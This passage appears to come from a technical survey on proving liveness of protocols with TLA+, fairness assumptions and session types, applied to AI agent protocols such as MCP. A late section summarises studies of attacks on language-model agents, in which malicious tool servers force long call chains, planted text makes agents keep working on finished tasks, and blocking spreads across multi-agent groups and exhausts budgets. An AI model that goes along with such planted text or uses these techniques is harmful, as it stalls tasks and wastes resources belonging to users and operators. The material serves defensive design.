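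Symmetry reduction can hide a liveness violation, as in a protocol with two identical agents, A and B, and one task. The agent that holds the task can finish it or hand it to the other agent. The only fairness assumption is that one of these steps eventually happens. The agents can pass the task back and forth forever, so "the task eventually finishes" is false. Symmetry reduction merges "A has the task" with "B has the task", so handing over the task leads from the merged state back to itself and looks like stuttering. A checker that uses only the merged states treats the loop as one in which no step happens, rejects it as unfair and wrongly reports that the property holds.

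According to Lamport's *Symmetry and Liveness* (2015), TLC at that time could miss a liveness violation when the specification and property were symmetric. If it reported a violation, he believed that the property really was false, but the printed run might contain steps that the protocol does not allow. For small models, it is best to turn symmetry off when checking liveness.

Contradictory assumptions make every property true, because no behaviour is left to violate it. *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant* (Helwer, 2018) gives an example with two actions, one that grants a user access to a device and one that revokes it. Helwer accidentally joined them with "and" instead of "or", so a single step had to do both, which is impossible, but his fairness assumptions required the actions to happen. No behaviour could satisfy the specification, so TLC accepted the claim that some user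 eventually gets access, even though no user could.

Helwer suggested that TLC should warn about specifications with no behaviours. Stephan Merz replied that this would help only in extreme cases. For example, the warning would not appear for the earlier mistake of leaving Restore out of `Next`, because the specification still has behaviours in which the link never fails.

### Testing a result

Most of these mistakes are easy to catch by running a few more checks whose results are known in advance.

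The most informative test is to weaken one fairness condition at a time. In the six-state model, changing strong fairness for Answer to weak fairness should produce the flapping lasso, and dropping fairness for Restore should produce a run in which the link stays down. If an expected lasso does not appear, either the condition was unnecessary or the model cannot represent the failure that the condition excludes. With the state constraint, dropping fairness for Restore still gives the expected violation, but weakening fairness for Answer changes nothing, so testing only Restore would miss the problem.

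When TLC reports a violation in a bounded model, raising the bound helps show whether the bound caused it. If the lasso ends at connection 3 with a bound of 3 and at connection 5 with a bound of 5, the bound is probably the cause.

It also helps to check that the awaited event is possible by asserting the opposite as an invariant, here that the host is never done. TLC should report a violation and print a run in which the host gets an answer. Vanlightly recommends this test because it is faster than a liveness check, but it shows only that the event is possible. In his example, two of six behaviours never reach the good state, and only the liveness check finds them.

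This test does not reveal contradictory fairness assumptions, because TLC ignores fairness when it checks invariants. To detect them, *Specifying Systems* recommends checking a liveness property that should be false. In the running example, one such property is "from some point on, the link stays up". In the correct protocol, the link can keep flapping after the host is done, so TLC should report a violation. If Restore is missing from `Next`, TLC accepts the property, which exposes the mistake. With Helwer's specification, TLC would have accepted even a property that no behaviour can satisfy.

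Helwer found his error in TLC's coverage statistics, which count how often each part of an action produced a new state. A count of zero means that either the specification is wrong or the model is too small to reach that part.

Some misleading results come from the checker itself. *TLC Liveness Checking Error-Reporting Bug* (Lamport, 2020) reports that when TLC ran out of memory during a liveness check, it printed an error message but exited as if it had succeeded, so a script would probably not detect the failure. *Possible TLC soundness bug when checking temporal properties* (Kuppe, 2024) describes a fault, present since at least 2009, that could affect liveness checks using several worker threads. Kuppe considered it very unlikely to occur in practice, but advised using a single worker until it was fixed. In *Why does this liveness property not work?* (2024), TLC wrongly reported that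 a variable that counts from 1 to 5 and stays there might never reach 5. Helwer traced this to a change made to TLC in August 2021. A report of a liveness result should therefore give the TLC version and the number of workers, and confirm that the search finished.

### Termination in Tendermint Fastsync

Fastsync, the Tendermint protocol mentioned earlier, lets a computer download the blocks it missed from its peers, some of which may be faulty. *Formal Specification and Model Checking of the Tendermint Blockchain Synchronization Protocol* (Braithwaite, Buchman and colleagues, 2020) models this in TLA+ with one correct peer, one faulty peer and four blocks. In the model, the computer and its peers take turns, and weak fairness ensures that they keep doing so.

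The researchers first checked whether the download always terminates. In early experiments they saw no violation, but only because TLC never finished its search. After they refined the specification, TLC found a counterexample at depth 7, which took 7 minutes and 25 seconds and 2.9 million states. *Tendermint Blockchain Synchronization* (2020), a longer paper by the same researchers, explains that faulty peers can keep the computer busy by sending blocks or by repeatedly joining and leaving the network.

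They then added the assumption that a global timeout eventually occurs. The model still had only two peers and four blocks. TLC found no violation up to depth 14, but the researchers stopped it after 24 hours and 461 million states, before it had finished. This does not prove termination, and the earlier experiments show that finding no counterexample in an unfinished search is weak evidence. In the longer paper, TLC did prove that the download terminates without a timeout, but only with one correct peer and no faulty ones.

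The researchers also used Apalache, a symbolic model checker, which uses logical formulas to represent many states at once. On a refined model, Apalache still found errors within 10 minutes, while TLC could not reach them within an hour. But Apalache supported only safety properties at the time, so its speed is not evidence of how quickly it could have checked termination.

The timeout can also end a download too early. TLC found runs where this happened when the researchers checked whether a finished download had reached the height of the chain. In another liveness problem, a faulty peer sends good blocks more slowly than the chain grows but quickly enough to avoid a timeout, so the download never catches up. The TLA+ model cannot express this relation between speeds, but the researchers isolated the problem with the help of other counterexamples and their English specification.

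Work on agents has met a similar limit. TLC checked progress for the admission protocol in Fernandez's *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) with one agent, but the results for two agents cover only safety.

### A ranking function for a three-step task

A proof with a ranking function uses the response rule introduced with the fairness assumptions and does not have to list states. The rule requires a rank that no step increases and a helpful action that always lowers it.

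Suppose a host has to complete three sub-tasks in order: gathering market data, calculating a risk and placing an order. It may retry each sub-task twice, and it declares failure if the third attempt fails. We want to prove that the host eventually finishes or declares failure. We rank each state by a triple (*s*, *r*, *w*), where *s* is the number of sub-tasks left, *r* is the number of retries left for the current one, and *w* is 1 if the host is about to start an attempt and 0 if an attempt is under way. We compare triples by *s* first, then *r*, then *w*. The finished and failed states have the lowest rank.

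| Step | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Host starts an attempt | (*s*, *r*, 1) | (*s*, *r*, 0) |
| Tool succeeds | (*s*, *r*, 0) | (*s* − 1, 2, 1), or finished |
| Tool fails, retries left | (*s*, *r*, 0) | (*s*, *r* − 1, 1) |
| Tool fails, no retries left | (*s*, 0, 0) | failure declared |
| Tool sends a progress report | (*s*, *r*, 0) | unchanged |

The helpful action is starting an attempt when *w* is 1, and a reply from the tool, whether success or failure, when *w* is 0. Each helpful action stays enabled until it happens, so weak fairness is enough to guarantee it. Each one also lowers the rank. Progress reports leave the rank unchanged and may continue for a long time, but they do not disable the reply. The rank starts at (3, 2, 1) and cannot fall forever, so the host eventually finishes or declares failure.

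Without progress reports, the longest run has 18 steps, because each of the three sub-tasks takes at most three attempts and each attempt has two steps. The same argument works for any number of sub-tasks and retries, whereas TLC would need a separate run for each combination. If retries are unlimited, *r* no longer exists and a failed attempt raises the rank from (*s*, 0) to (*s*, 1), so the proof fails at the step that makes an endless run possible.

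Bargmann and Wehrheim used their version of the rule to show that a ticket lock, which gives each waiting thread a number and serves them in order, never starves a thread. The proof covers any number of threads, but a person must find a suitable rank and the conditions that go with it.

### Replacing liveness with a chain of safety properties

If every stage of a process has a known limit, a series of safety properties can prove that the whole process ends. Simic and Baddam, in *Achieving Full Liveness Proofs via a Systematic Assume-Guarantee Approach*, did this for a circuit in a Qualcomm processor that goes through 128 memory entries and marks outdated ones as invalid. They proved that every request eventually finishes, which a direct check had not done after a week.

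They chose an internal event that keeps recurring while the circuit works, and used it as a clock. Their chain included the following claims:

1. The event occurs within 4 clock cycles.
2. The circuit moves to the next entry within 2 occurrences of the event.
3. It leaves the state in which it goes through the entries within 261 occurrences, which is 2 for each of 128 entries plus 5 to spare.
4. It finishes the whole request within 650 occurrences.

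Each claim has a limit, so each is a safety property, and the checker could assume the claims it had already proved when checking the next. The fourth claim took about seven hours to check, and the original liveness property then took about seven minutes.

The claims needed additional invariants to pass. The checker's attempt to prove the third claim failed on a run that began at entry 124 with 256 events already counted, a combination the real circuit cannot reach. Simic and Baddam ruled it out with an invariant that relates the two numbers. They found most of this work hard to automate because it depended on knowing the design well.

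The same approach works for the three-step task. The host makes at most nine attempts. If each attempt ends within *T* seconds and the host starts the next one within *S* seconds, the task ends within 9(*T* + *S*) seconds. Simic and Baddam could prove the limit for their event from the circuit, but the host has to enforce *T* with a timeout and count a late attempt as failed.

Liveness properties are better at finding progress bugs than safety properties written directly. On several designs at NVIDIA, Garg found about four times as many bugs of this kind with liveness properties. A liveness property states the intended result, whereas someone writing safety properties has to predict how a circuit might get stuck. It therefore makes sense to write the liveness property first and look for a chain if the check does not finish. Notation can also cause errors, because in the hardware language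 Garg uses, an "eventually" without the keyword `strong` passes even if the event never happens.

### Session types

A session type specifies which messages a protocol participant may send and receive, and in what order. With multiparty session types, a designer can write one global type for the whole protocol and derive a local type for each participant. A type checker then compares each program with its local type. If all programs match, a general theorem guarantees properties of the whole system, with no need to explore its states.

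*Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (Yoshida and van Glabbeek, 2026) presents the first machine-checked proof of such a theorem for liveness, in about 14,000 lines for the proof assistant Rocq. Liveness here means that a participant waiting to send or receive eventually takes part in a communication. The proof covers synchronous communication, in which a message is sent and received in a single step, and uses a formal definition of fair runs.

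The theorem applies only to balanced global types. A type is balanced if, from any point, there is a limit on how long the protocol can continue without involving each of the remaining participants. The review protocol described earlier is not balanced if the publisher is a separate participant, because the author and reviewer can exchange drafts forever and the publisher hears from them only after an approval. This violates liveness in the theorem's sense, since the publisher may wait forever for a message. But a designer who needs such a loop cannot use the theorem to prove even the weaker property that every submission gets a verdict.

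The theorem also assumes that every participant runs a program that matches its type, which a host's developer cannot check for a remote server.

*Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2027) calculates how likely progress is when it is not certain. The programs it analyses can make random choices with known probabilities. Choices that depend on data, such as whether a counter is above zero, become nondeterministic in the types, so the analysis allows for any outcome. This can reduce a program with infinitely many states to a finite Markov decision process. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates the lowest probability of the desired behaviour over all fair schedulers (fair ways of deciding who acts next). This is a lower bound on the probability of that behaviour in the original program.

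In the paper's example, a worker drives a counter up or down and sometimes switches direction. Each switch to "down" has a 0.1 probability of causing a deadlock, and each switch to "up" has a 0.2 probability of ending the session successfully. In the worst case, the worker keeps switching, starting with a switch to "down". If *d* is the probability of an eventual deadlock, then *d* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × *d*, because the session returns to its starting point only if it avoids both the deadlock and the successful end. This gives *d* = 5/14, so the session has at least a 9/14 probability of avoiding deadlock, or about 64%.

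For liveness, Junge and colleagues identify the states in which the session has become livelocked and calculate the highest probability of reaching them. Subtracting this from 1 gives the lowest probability that the session is live. This bound is more useful than a failed liveness check when a protocol has a small but known chance of getting stuck. The calculation requires probabilities as input, and for a language model or a remote server they would have to come from measurements.

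## Testing whether an adversary can break the assumptions

A proof of *waiting leads to done* has the form

Spec ∧ F ⇒ L

where F combines the fairness assumptions and L is the liveness property. The proof covers only the runs in which F is true. An attacker who makes F false does not refute the theorem, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about that run, and the host may wait forever.

The formula also implies that an attacker can stall the protocol within the model only by breaking at least one fairness assumption. If a run satisfies `Spec` but leaves the host waiting forever, L is false, so F must be false too. The fairness assumptions are therefore a complete list of targets for an attacker trying to stall the modeled protocol. Breaking one does not always stall it, however. For example, if the link fails for good after the host has its answer, weak fairness of Restore is false but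 L is still true.

In the running example, F consists of strong fairness for Answer and weak fairness for Restore. The Restore condition requires whoever controls the link to repair it. If the attacker controls the link, the proof relies on the attacker to undo the attack. But the attacker can cut the link once while the host is waiting and leave it down, and strong fairness for Answer doesn't prevent this.

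Machine closure, which guarantees that some fair continuation exists after the cut, doesn't prevent it either, because every such continuation contains a Restore step that only the attacker can take.

### Rerunning the check with an attacker

Sorting the actions by who takes them, as AgentThread does with its protocol, environment and adversary labels, makes this problem easy to find. The modeller can then change the fairness assumptions in two ways and run TLC again:

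- Drop fairness for every action the attacker takes.
- Weaken strong fairness to weak fairness for any action of an honest party that the attacker can disable.

Suppose the attacker can cut the link, but an honest operator always repairs it. Each time the link comes back, the attacker cuts it again before the server has answered. Strong fairness for Answer excludes this run, although the server has done nothing wrong. The assumption therefore limits the attacker, which is easy to overlook because the formula refers only to the server's action. Weak fairness for Answer doesn't limit the attacker, and the server can satisfy it alone.

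| Attacker | Fairness that remains | A run in which the host waits forever |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the link | weak for Answer | The link goes down and stays down |
| Controls the server | weak for Restore | The link stays up and the server never answers |
| Can cut the link but not prevent its repair | weak for Answer and Restore | The link keeps going down and up |

*Waiting leads to done* fails in all three cases. Strong fairness for Answer might still be reasonable without an attacker, since ordinary network faults aren't timed to occur just before an answer.

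### Why safety is different

Adding adversary actions to a model can only strengthen a safety result. Deleting actions preserves invariants, as described earlier, so an invariant that holds with the attacker in the model also holds without one. The invariant may well hold even if the attacker can drop every message.

A liveness property fails in a model that lets the attacker block every message, because the host can then wait forever. A liveness proof therefore has to rule out some of the attacker's behaviour.

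Adding adversary actions can make a liveness check pass when it should fail. *Model Checking under Fairness in ProB* (Williams, de Ruiter and Fokkink, 2012) gives a small example in which a sender transmits a random number once and the recipient accepts only the hash of that number, so the two can never communicate over an honest network. The paper then adds an intruder that Roscoe had designed for safety checks, which learns every message it sees and always offers to send anything it can compute. The intruder hashes the number and delivers the result, and the recipient signals success in every complete run. Always offering to send messages does no harm in a safety check, but here the protocol makes progress only because the intruder helps. The paper corrects the model by letting the intruder refuse any set of messages at any time.

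A model of an agent protocol can contain the same mistake. Suppose we delete Answer from the running example and add an adversary action, Forge, that gives a waiting host a false answer. If the modeller assumes weak fairness for every action, *waiting leads to done* holds, because fairness forces the attacker to forge an answer.

Safety proofs also rest on assumptions an attacker can break. The proof of HP9, for example, needs a correct validator. Zheng and colleagues assume secure transport beneath the protocols they check, and symbolic protocol analysis normally assumes that the attacker can't break the cryptography. If an attacker steals a key, a safety theorem may no longer apply, just as a liveness theorem no longer applies when an attacker cuts a link.

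In *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer describe the same problem in robotics. No robot can guarantee that it will never collide if others are trying to hit it. They therefore prove the weaker property that the robot has stopped before any collision. For liveness, an obstacle that can move freely can always block the robot's path, and listing all the conditions that would let the robot through is often impractical.

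The objection is correct, so a safety proof needs an audit of its assumptions too. Most of these assumptions are about what an attacker cannot do, such as forge a signature, and a defender can support them with cryptography or isolation. Liveness assumptions, by contrast, usually require somebody to act, and a defender often has no way to force them. Mitsch and colleagues point out another difference. If every robot follows a suitable rule against causing collisions, all of them are safe, but their goals may still conflict, for instance if one wants to stay on a spot that another has to reach. Two agents that need the same lock can have the same conflict.

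### Who controls each assumption

An audit of a liveness claim should list each assumption the claim depends on, who can make that assumption false, and how. The table below covers six assumptions common in agent protocols.

| Assumption | Who controls it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| *Message delivery*: a message that the sender keeps resending eventually arrives | Network operators and any gateway or relay on the route | An attacker drops every copy, or delays each one until it is useless |
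| *Server response*: every call eventually gets a final result | The tool server or remote agent | The server stays silent, or keeps asking for another step |
| *Scheduling*: a process that can run eventually does | The host's operator, and indirectly everyone who sends it work | Other jobs always go first |
| *Model choices*: the language model eventually stops, approves or picks a useful action | The model's provider, and anyone whose text the model reads | Planted text persuades the model that the task is unfinished |
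| *Human approval*: a person eventually decides | The approver, and anyone who can send them requests | The person is away, or has too many requests to reach this one |
| *Shared quotas*: enough money, tokens or calls remain | Everyone who draws on the quota | An attacker uses it up first |

HP13 and HP14 state the second assumption as formulas. When a host connects to public tool servers, strangers can make that assumption false.

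Several assumptions depend on more than one party, and the less obvious party often matters more. A company may run its own host and choose its own language model, but other people write the web pages, documents and tool results that the model reads. Within the host, it may be safe to assume that the operating system schedules processes fairly, but not that every request gets through a queue that any customer can fill.

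### Approval that is always possible and may never come

An attacker can prevent a step without making it impossible. Suppose a language model reviews drafts, and an attacker who influences what it reads lowers its approval probability in round *n* to 1/(*n* + 1)². These are the same probabilities as in van Glabbeek's example, except that here the attacker causes the decline.

The probability of rejection in round *n* is

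1 − 1/(*n* + 1)² = *n*(*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1)²

To get the probability that the reviewer rejects the draft in all of the first *N* rounds, we multiply these fractions. Most of the factors cancel:

(1·3)/(2·2) × (2·4)/(3·3) × … × *N*(*N* + 2)/(*N* + 1)² = (*N* + 2)/(2(*N* + 1))

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/2, the probability that approval never comes. Strong fairness for Approve would exclude all the runs without approval, even though together they have probability 1/2.

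The next table compares this attacker with a reviewer whose odds stay constant and an attacker who lowers the odds more slowly. The odds start at 1/4 in all three cases.

| Approval probability in round *n* | No approval in 5 rounds | In 20 rounds | In 100 rounds | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 24% | 0.3% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 1/(*n* + 3) | 38% | 13% | 2.9% | 0 |
| 1/(*n* + 1)² | 58% | 52% | 50.5% | 50% |

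In the middle row approval comes with probability 1, but the average number of rounds is infinite.

The last column depends on the sum of the approval probabilities over all rounds. If the sum is finite and no single probability is 1, there is a positive chance that approval never comes. A useful guarantee needs a floor, a probability *p* above zero such that the chance of approval in each round is at least *p*, whatever the attacker does and whatever happened in earlier rounds. The average wait is then at most 1/*p* rounds. A test for this floor has to let an attacker keep working on the same draft, and it still covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

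### Dropped messages and resilient channels

Researchers who verify security protocols have faced the problem of message delivery for decades. They usually assume a Dolev–Yao adversary, which may drop every message. Williams and colleagues show that strong fairness doesn't guarantee delivery against this adversary. In their second example, a sender repeats the same message forever and the recipient is always ready to receive it. The model checker ProB finds two kinds of run in which the message is never delivered. In the first, the intruder is willing to deliver the message again and again, but the sender always sends another copy first. Strong fairness excludes this run. In the second, the intruder always refuses to deliver the message. Strong fairness doesn't exclude this run, because delivery is never available.

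Fair exchange protocols let two parties swap items, such as a payment and a signed receipt, so that neither ends up with both. ("Fair" here refers to the exchange, not to scheduling.) These protocols need to make progress even with an attacker on the network. Proofs about them commonly assume that at least some messages travel over *resilient channels*, which may delay a message but must eventually deliver it. Often only the channel to or from a trusted third party has to be resilient.

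In *An intruder model for verifying liveness in security protocols*, Cederquist and Torabi Dashti (2006) built this assumption into a model of the attacker. They proved that, for a class of liveness properties, their intruder is equivalent to a Dolev–Yao intruder that does not delay delivery forever. Williams and colleagues extended this work by giving the intruder a list of messages that have been sent but not yet delivered. The intruder can't refuse to deliver a message on the list, but it can choose when to deliver it, and it can refuse any other message. With this intruder and strong fairness, they used ProB to confirm that the recipient in the second example eventually gets the message. Williams and colleagues tested only tiny examples and left full exchange protocols for later work.

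In *A Novel Approach for Reasoning about Liveness in Cryptographic Protocols*, Backes, Dreier and colleagues (2017) analysed fair exchange protocols with machine assistance, without limiting the number of sessions or the size of messages. They found new attacks and proved that repaired versions of the protocols guarantee that the exchange is fair and that it terminates.

These proofs make a narrow assumption explicit, which is better than assuming fairness for everything. But the restricted intruder is still a model, so somebody has to provide a channel that the real attacker can't block forever, for instance by using several independent network providers. For a tool call over the public internet, a host's developer can usually claim only that a permanent block is unlikely.

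### Progress can fail although every message arrives

Reliable delivery isn't always enough. The impossibility theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, mentioned earlier, holds even if the network eventually delivers every message. Suppose several computers must agree on 0 or 1 by a deterministic protocol that has to work even if one of them crashes. Call a state *undecided* if both outcomes are still reachable from it. The argument has three steps:

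1. Some initial state is undecided.
2. From any undecided state, and for any message still in transit, there is a way to deliver that message, perhaps after some others, and end in another undecided state.
3. An adversary who schedules deliveries can therefore repeat step 2 forever, always choosing the message that has waited longest.

In the resulting run, every message arrives and every computer keeps taking steps, but no computer ever decides. Although none has to crash, the possibility of a crash matters because it prevents the protocol from waiting for any particular computer.

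Something similar can happen to a single tool call. Suppose a host abandons a call after a timeout and repeats it under a new number. If each answer arrives just after the host has abandoned its call, the host still has no answer it will accept, even though the network has delivered everything.

*Partial synchrony* is the usual way around the impossibility result. It assumes that from some unknown moment on, messages arrive within a fixed time. The survey by Bondarev and colleagues cites a proof of this kind for the Stellar protocol. When there is an attacker, the assumption requires that the attack eventually stops or pauses for long enough. An attacker who keeps returning after short pauses violates it.

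Randomness is another way around it. If the computers flip coins that the adversary can't predict, the adversary can't arrange the schedule to suit each outcome. No message can change a fair coin's odds, so each outcome keeps a minimum probability, which a language model's judgement doesn't guarantee. But even proofs about randomised protocols often restrict the scheduler. Bondarev and colleagues report that the verification of the Red Belly blockchain assumed a *round-rigid* adversary, which completes all the steps of one round before it allows any step of the next. A real attacker might hold back one participant's messages while the others move several rounds ahead. The proof covers that attacker only if a further argument shows that such runs are equivalent to round-rigid ones.

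### Consensus papers disagree about what they assume

In *What's Live?*, Chand and Liu (2020) compared the liveness claims of 31 consensus algorithms and variants. Only 18 of the descriptions discuss liveness, and 11 give some kind of proof. Together, those 18 make seven different assumptions about servers and claim six different kinds of progress, from "enough servers vote for the same value" to "every client gets a response".

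Chand and Liu also sorted all 31 by what they assume about the network:

| Assumption about messages | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Messages may or may not arrive | 15 |
| Every message eventually arrives, at least if the sender repeats it | 10 |
| Every message arrives within a known time | 6 |

No liveness property can follow from the first assumption, since it allows the network to lose every message. Chand and Liu also include in this group papers that don't state their assumption precisely. One revised description of Viewstamped Replication, for example, requires only that some processes "are able to communicate". The intended assumption was probably stronger, but readers can't check a proof against it because it isn't written down.

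Some assumptions about servers are subtly too weak to guarantee progress. EPaxos assumes that from some point on, a quorum (a large enough group of servers) is always working correctly, but it doesn't have to be the same quorum from one moment to the next. In the counterexample, an adversary delays the leading server's messages until another server takes over, then does the same to the new leader. The servers never agree, even though at most one is faulty at any moment and every message eventually arrives.

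Other assumptions are so strong that they make progress trivial. When Google's engineers tested the liveness of Chubby, a service that coordinates other programs, they switched off their fault injector, let all the servers recover and then checked that the system continued. This is a sensible test for deadlocks left by earlier failures, but it provides no evidence about progress during failures.

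Strong assumptions don't guarantee the progress that clients need. In one variant of Paxos, servers compete to place their clients' requests in numbered slots, and a server that loses a slot tries the next one. It can lose every time, so a client may wait forever (starvation) even if no server fails. Proving the weaker claim that the group keeps agreeing on values would not rule this out.

Agent protocols have fewer liveness proofs to compare, but readers can still ask whether each proof's conclusion follows from its stated assumptions and whether those assumptions would hold during an attack.

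### Attacks that stall, loop or exhaust agents

Recent experiments show how easily an outsider can influence several of the assumptions in the audit table. None of them tests a human approver.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack by a malicious MCP server that keeps the original tool's name and interface. The server leads the agent through a long series of unnecessary calls before returning the correct result. The tests covered six language models and 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. With one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the average query on the first collection took 81,830 output tokens instead of 260. The attack worked and still left the user with a correct answer in 96.2% of cases, compared with a 98.1% success rate for the honest server. The largest increase in output tokens, for another model, was 658-fold.

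*Waiting leads to done* holds in these successful runs because the property allows any finite delay. The server also decides how long the series lasts, so a host without its own limit depends on the attacker to end it. The attack filled 35% to 74% of the memory that the graphics processors use to track requests in progress, which leaves less room for other users' requests.

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on an agent's decision to stop. Many agents use their own language model to judge whether a task is finished, based partly on text from outside. The researchers planted text that made finished work look incomplete. They tested eight language models, 60 tasks and ten types of misleading text, with five runs of each combination. Fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average. A system that adapted the text to each model raised the average to 3.57, with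 a maximum of 25. Tasks with a clear test of completion, such as mathematics, were harder to prolong than open-ended ones.

The experiment used simulated tools, and it showed that the number of steps could be multiplied, not that a run could go on forever. But the results are evidence against treating the model's choice to stop as a random event with a fixed probability, since that probability depends on text that an attacker can write.

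Whether such influence leads to an endless run depends on the program around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their analyser reported 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one confirmed case, the program keeps calling the model until it stops requesting web searches, so only the model's output can trigger the loop's exit.

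| Cause (a loop can have several) | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| No strong limit | 68 |
| Tool results control the retries | 28 |
| The model controls when to stop | 26 |
| No exit from the loop | 23 |

The 47 projects are less than 1% of those searched, which suggests that most loops have some limit or that the analyser missed many. By design, it ignored agents that run without making progress for reasons the code doesn't show. The researchers confirmed the loops by reading code rather than by attacking running systems. Still, for loops that tools or the model control, a proof that the agent stops would need a fairness assumption about a tool or a model, and an ordinary user's input may be enough to break that assumption.

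In systems with several agents, a stall can spread. *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as blocked if, from some time onward, it gives only the same useless kind of response. This has the form ◇□(blocked), which is how a liveness property fails. The paper's attack starts at one randomly chosen agent and passes from each agent to its neighbours. In groups of ten agents that could all read each other's messages, it blocked between 30% and 92% of them, depending on the framework and the model. In groups with more restricted connections, it blocked between 57% and 98%, and the attack usually peaked within four to eight turns.

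The models in this experiment are now old, and a simpler attack did about as well or better in a few of the settings. An experiment of about twenty turns can't show that an agent stays blocked forever. But it does show that failures in a group of agents may not be independent. A proof that assumes most agents keep working needs a reason why one bad message can't stop them all.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied attacks on the budget. A host usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, including earlier tool results, and pays for all of it again. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls to the model process

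*N·P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

input tokens. With *P* = 1,000 and *T* = 2,000, ten calls process 100,000 tokens and twenty process 400,000. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the cost, so an attacker who controls one tool's results gains both by making them longer and by prompting further calls.

In 243 test sessions across six families of models, the total input reached up to 14,293 times the size of the first prompt. The most expensive attack session cost only $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for a harmless one, but an attacker can repeat the attack. Zhang and colleagues also examined 95 randomly chosen public repositories of MCP server and transport code. Only 17 had any relevant safeguard, and one of those limited cost. The lack of cost limits in this code is less alarming because the host is a better place for them, as Zhang and colleagues also argue.

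A spending limit stops an attacker from running up the bill indefinitely, but the attacker can still use up the budget so that the task stops unfinished. If several users share the budget, their tasks stop too. The limit is a sound safety property, but every liveness proof about the same host must also assume that enough of the budget is left when a request arrives.

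## Removing assumptions that an adversary controls

An attacker cannot stall a protocol if its liveness proof needs only steps that the host can take alone. In the running example this takes one new action, Timeout, which moves the host from waiting to a new value, failed:

```
Timeout  == host = "waiting" /\ host' = "failed"
            /\ UNCHANGED <<link, asked>>
Next     == Ask \/ Answer \/ Timeout \/ Cut \/ Restore
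FairSpec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Timeout)
Live     == (host = "waiting") ~> (host \in {"done", "failed"})
```

The only fairness assumption left is weak fairness for Timeout. To prove `Live`, suppose that the host is waiting in some behaviour of `FairSpec` and is never done or failed afterwards. Only Answer and Timeout take the host out of waiting, so it waits forever. Timeout's only condition is that the host is waiting, so it stays enabled. By weak fairness, Timeout eventually occurs and the host fails, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. The proof does not depend on the link, so it holds whatever an attacker does to the link.

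Manna and Pnueli's proof rule now works too, without a limit on the number of cuts. The rank is 1 while the host waits and 0 afterwards, Timeout is the helpful action, and Cut and Restore leave the rank unchanged.

The timeout guarantees that the host stops waiting, but not that it gets an answer. `Live` stays true even if we delete Answer from the protocol. It is also true of a host that gives up the moment it has asked, because the model puts no lower limit on how long Timeout takes. For the same reason, *waiting leads to done* is now false even with strong fairness for Answer and weak fairness for Restore. A useful claim about answers has to include time bounds. If every answer arrives within *D* seconds and the host waits longer than *D*, the host ends up done. This claim still depends on the server and the link, but if they fail, the host still stops waiting, only without an answer.

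### Adding a deadline

"The host stops waiting within 30 seconds" is a safety property, because a host that is still waiting in the 31st second has already violated it. To express this in the model, let a variable `waited` count the seconds since the host asked. A new action, Tick, adds one second while the host waits, and Timeout becomes possible only when `waited` reaches 30. At that point the model disables Tick until the host has left the waiting state. The requirement is then an invariant:

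□(host = waiting ⇒ waited ≤ 30)

TLC can check this invariant without any fairness assumption, but the invariant still holds if the modeller forgets Timeout, because the model's clock stops at 30 while the host waits forever. Checking `Live` in the timed model as well, with weak fairness for Tick and Timeout, is worthwhile because that check fails if Timeout is missing.

Disabling Tick at 30 also implicitly assumes that the host's scheduler runs the timeout code before any more time passes. A real scheduler may run it up to *d* seconds late, in which case the timeout is guaranteed only within 30 + *d* seconds. If timeouts wait in the host's work queue, an attacker who can fill that queue can increase *d*, so timeouts need priority or a separate queue.

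The host should also use a clock that only moves forward, because a timer based on the time of day runs too long if somebody sets the clock back. Assumptions about the host are easier to defend than a fairness assumption about a stranger's server, because the host's operator can test and enforce them.

### A time budget for retries

Suppose a host can use two servers and tries each of them up to three times. It allows 30 seconds per attempt and pauses for 5 seconds between attempts. There are at most six attempts and five pauses, so the host has an answer or declares failure within

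6 × 30 + 5 × 5 = 205 seconds

If each of these eleven timers can be one second late, the limit rises to 216 seconds. The order of the attempts affects how soon the host tries the second server, but not the total. If the first server is silent, a host that makes all three attempts on it first turns to the second after 105 seconds, while a host that alternates between them does so after 35 seconds.

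The time budget for a nested call also has to fit within the caller's timeout. If the first server calls another service under the same 205-second policy, the server's own caller may give up after 30 seconds while the work continues. The server could then have several abandoned jobs running for the same request.

Each attempt still ends within 30 seconds, but with unlimited retries the whole request has no time bound. After *n* failed attempts and the pauses between them, up to 35*n* − 5 seconds have passed, and the host can always start another attempt.

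If the timer restarts with every progress message, even a single attempt can last forever. A malicious server can send "still working" every 29 seconds. In the model, each message sets `waited` back to 0, so the invariant above remains true while the host waits forever. Timeout is never enabled, so even strong fairness does not require it to occur. The host needs a second timer that starts with the request and that no message can reset. With a maximum of 120 seconds per attempt, the budget becomes 6 × 120 + 25 = 745 seconds.

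### What MCP and A2A require

Both protocols use "must" for absolute requirements, "should" for recommendations that an implementer may set aside for good reason, and "may" for options. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the version of 28 July, states that a sender should set a timeout for every request and, when it expires, cancel the request and stop waiting. The sender may restart the timer when it receives a progress message, but it should always enforce a maximum, "to limit the impact of a misbehaving client or server". These rules use only "should" and "may", so a host that waits forever can still conform to MCP. A proof that a host makes progress therefore has to establish that the host's code sets the timers.

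For longer jobs, a server can answer a tool call with a task, which the host then polls. In July, the Model Context Protocol moved tasks from the experimental part of its core into an extension. *Tasks*, the extension's description, lists five states for a task, which are working, in need of input, completed, failed and cancelled. The last three are final. The server alone decides whether to create a task, and it may give the task an unlimited lifetime.

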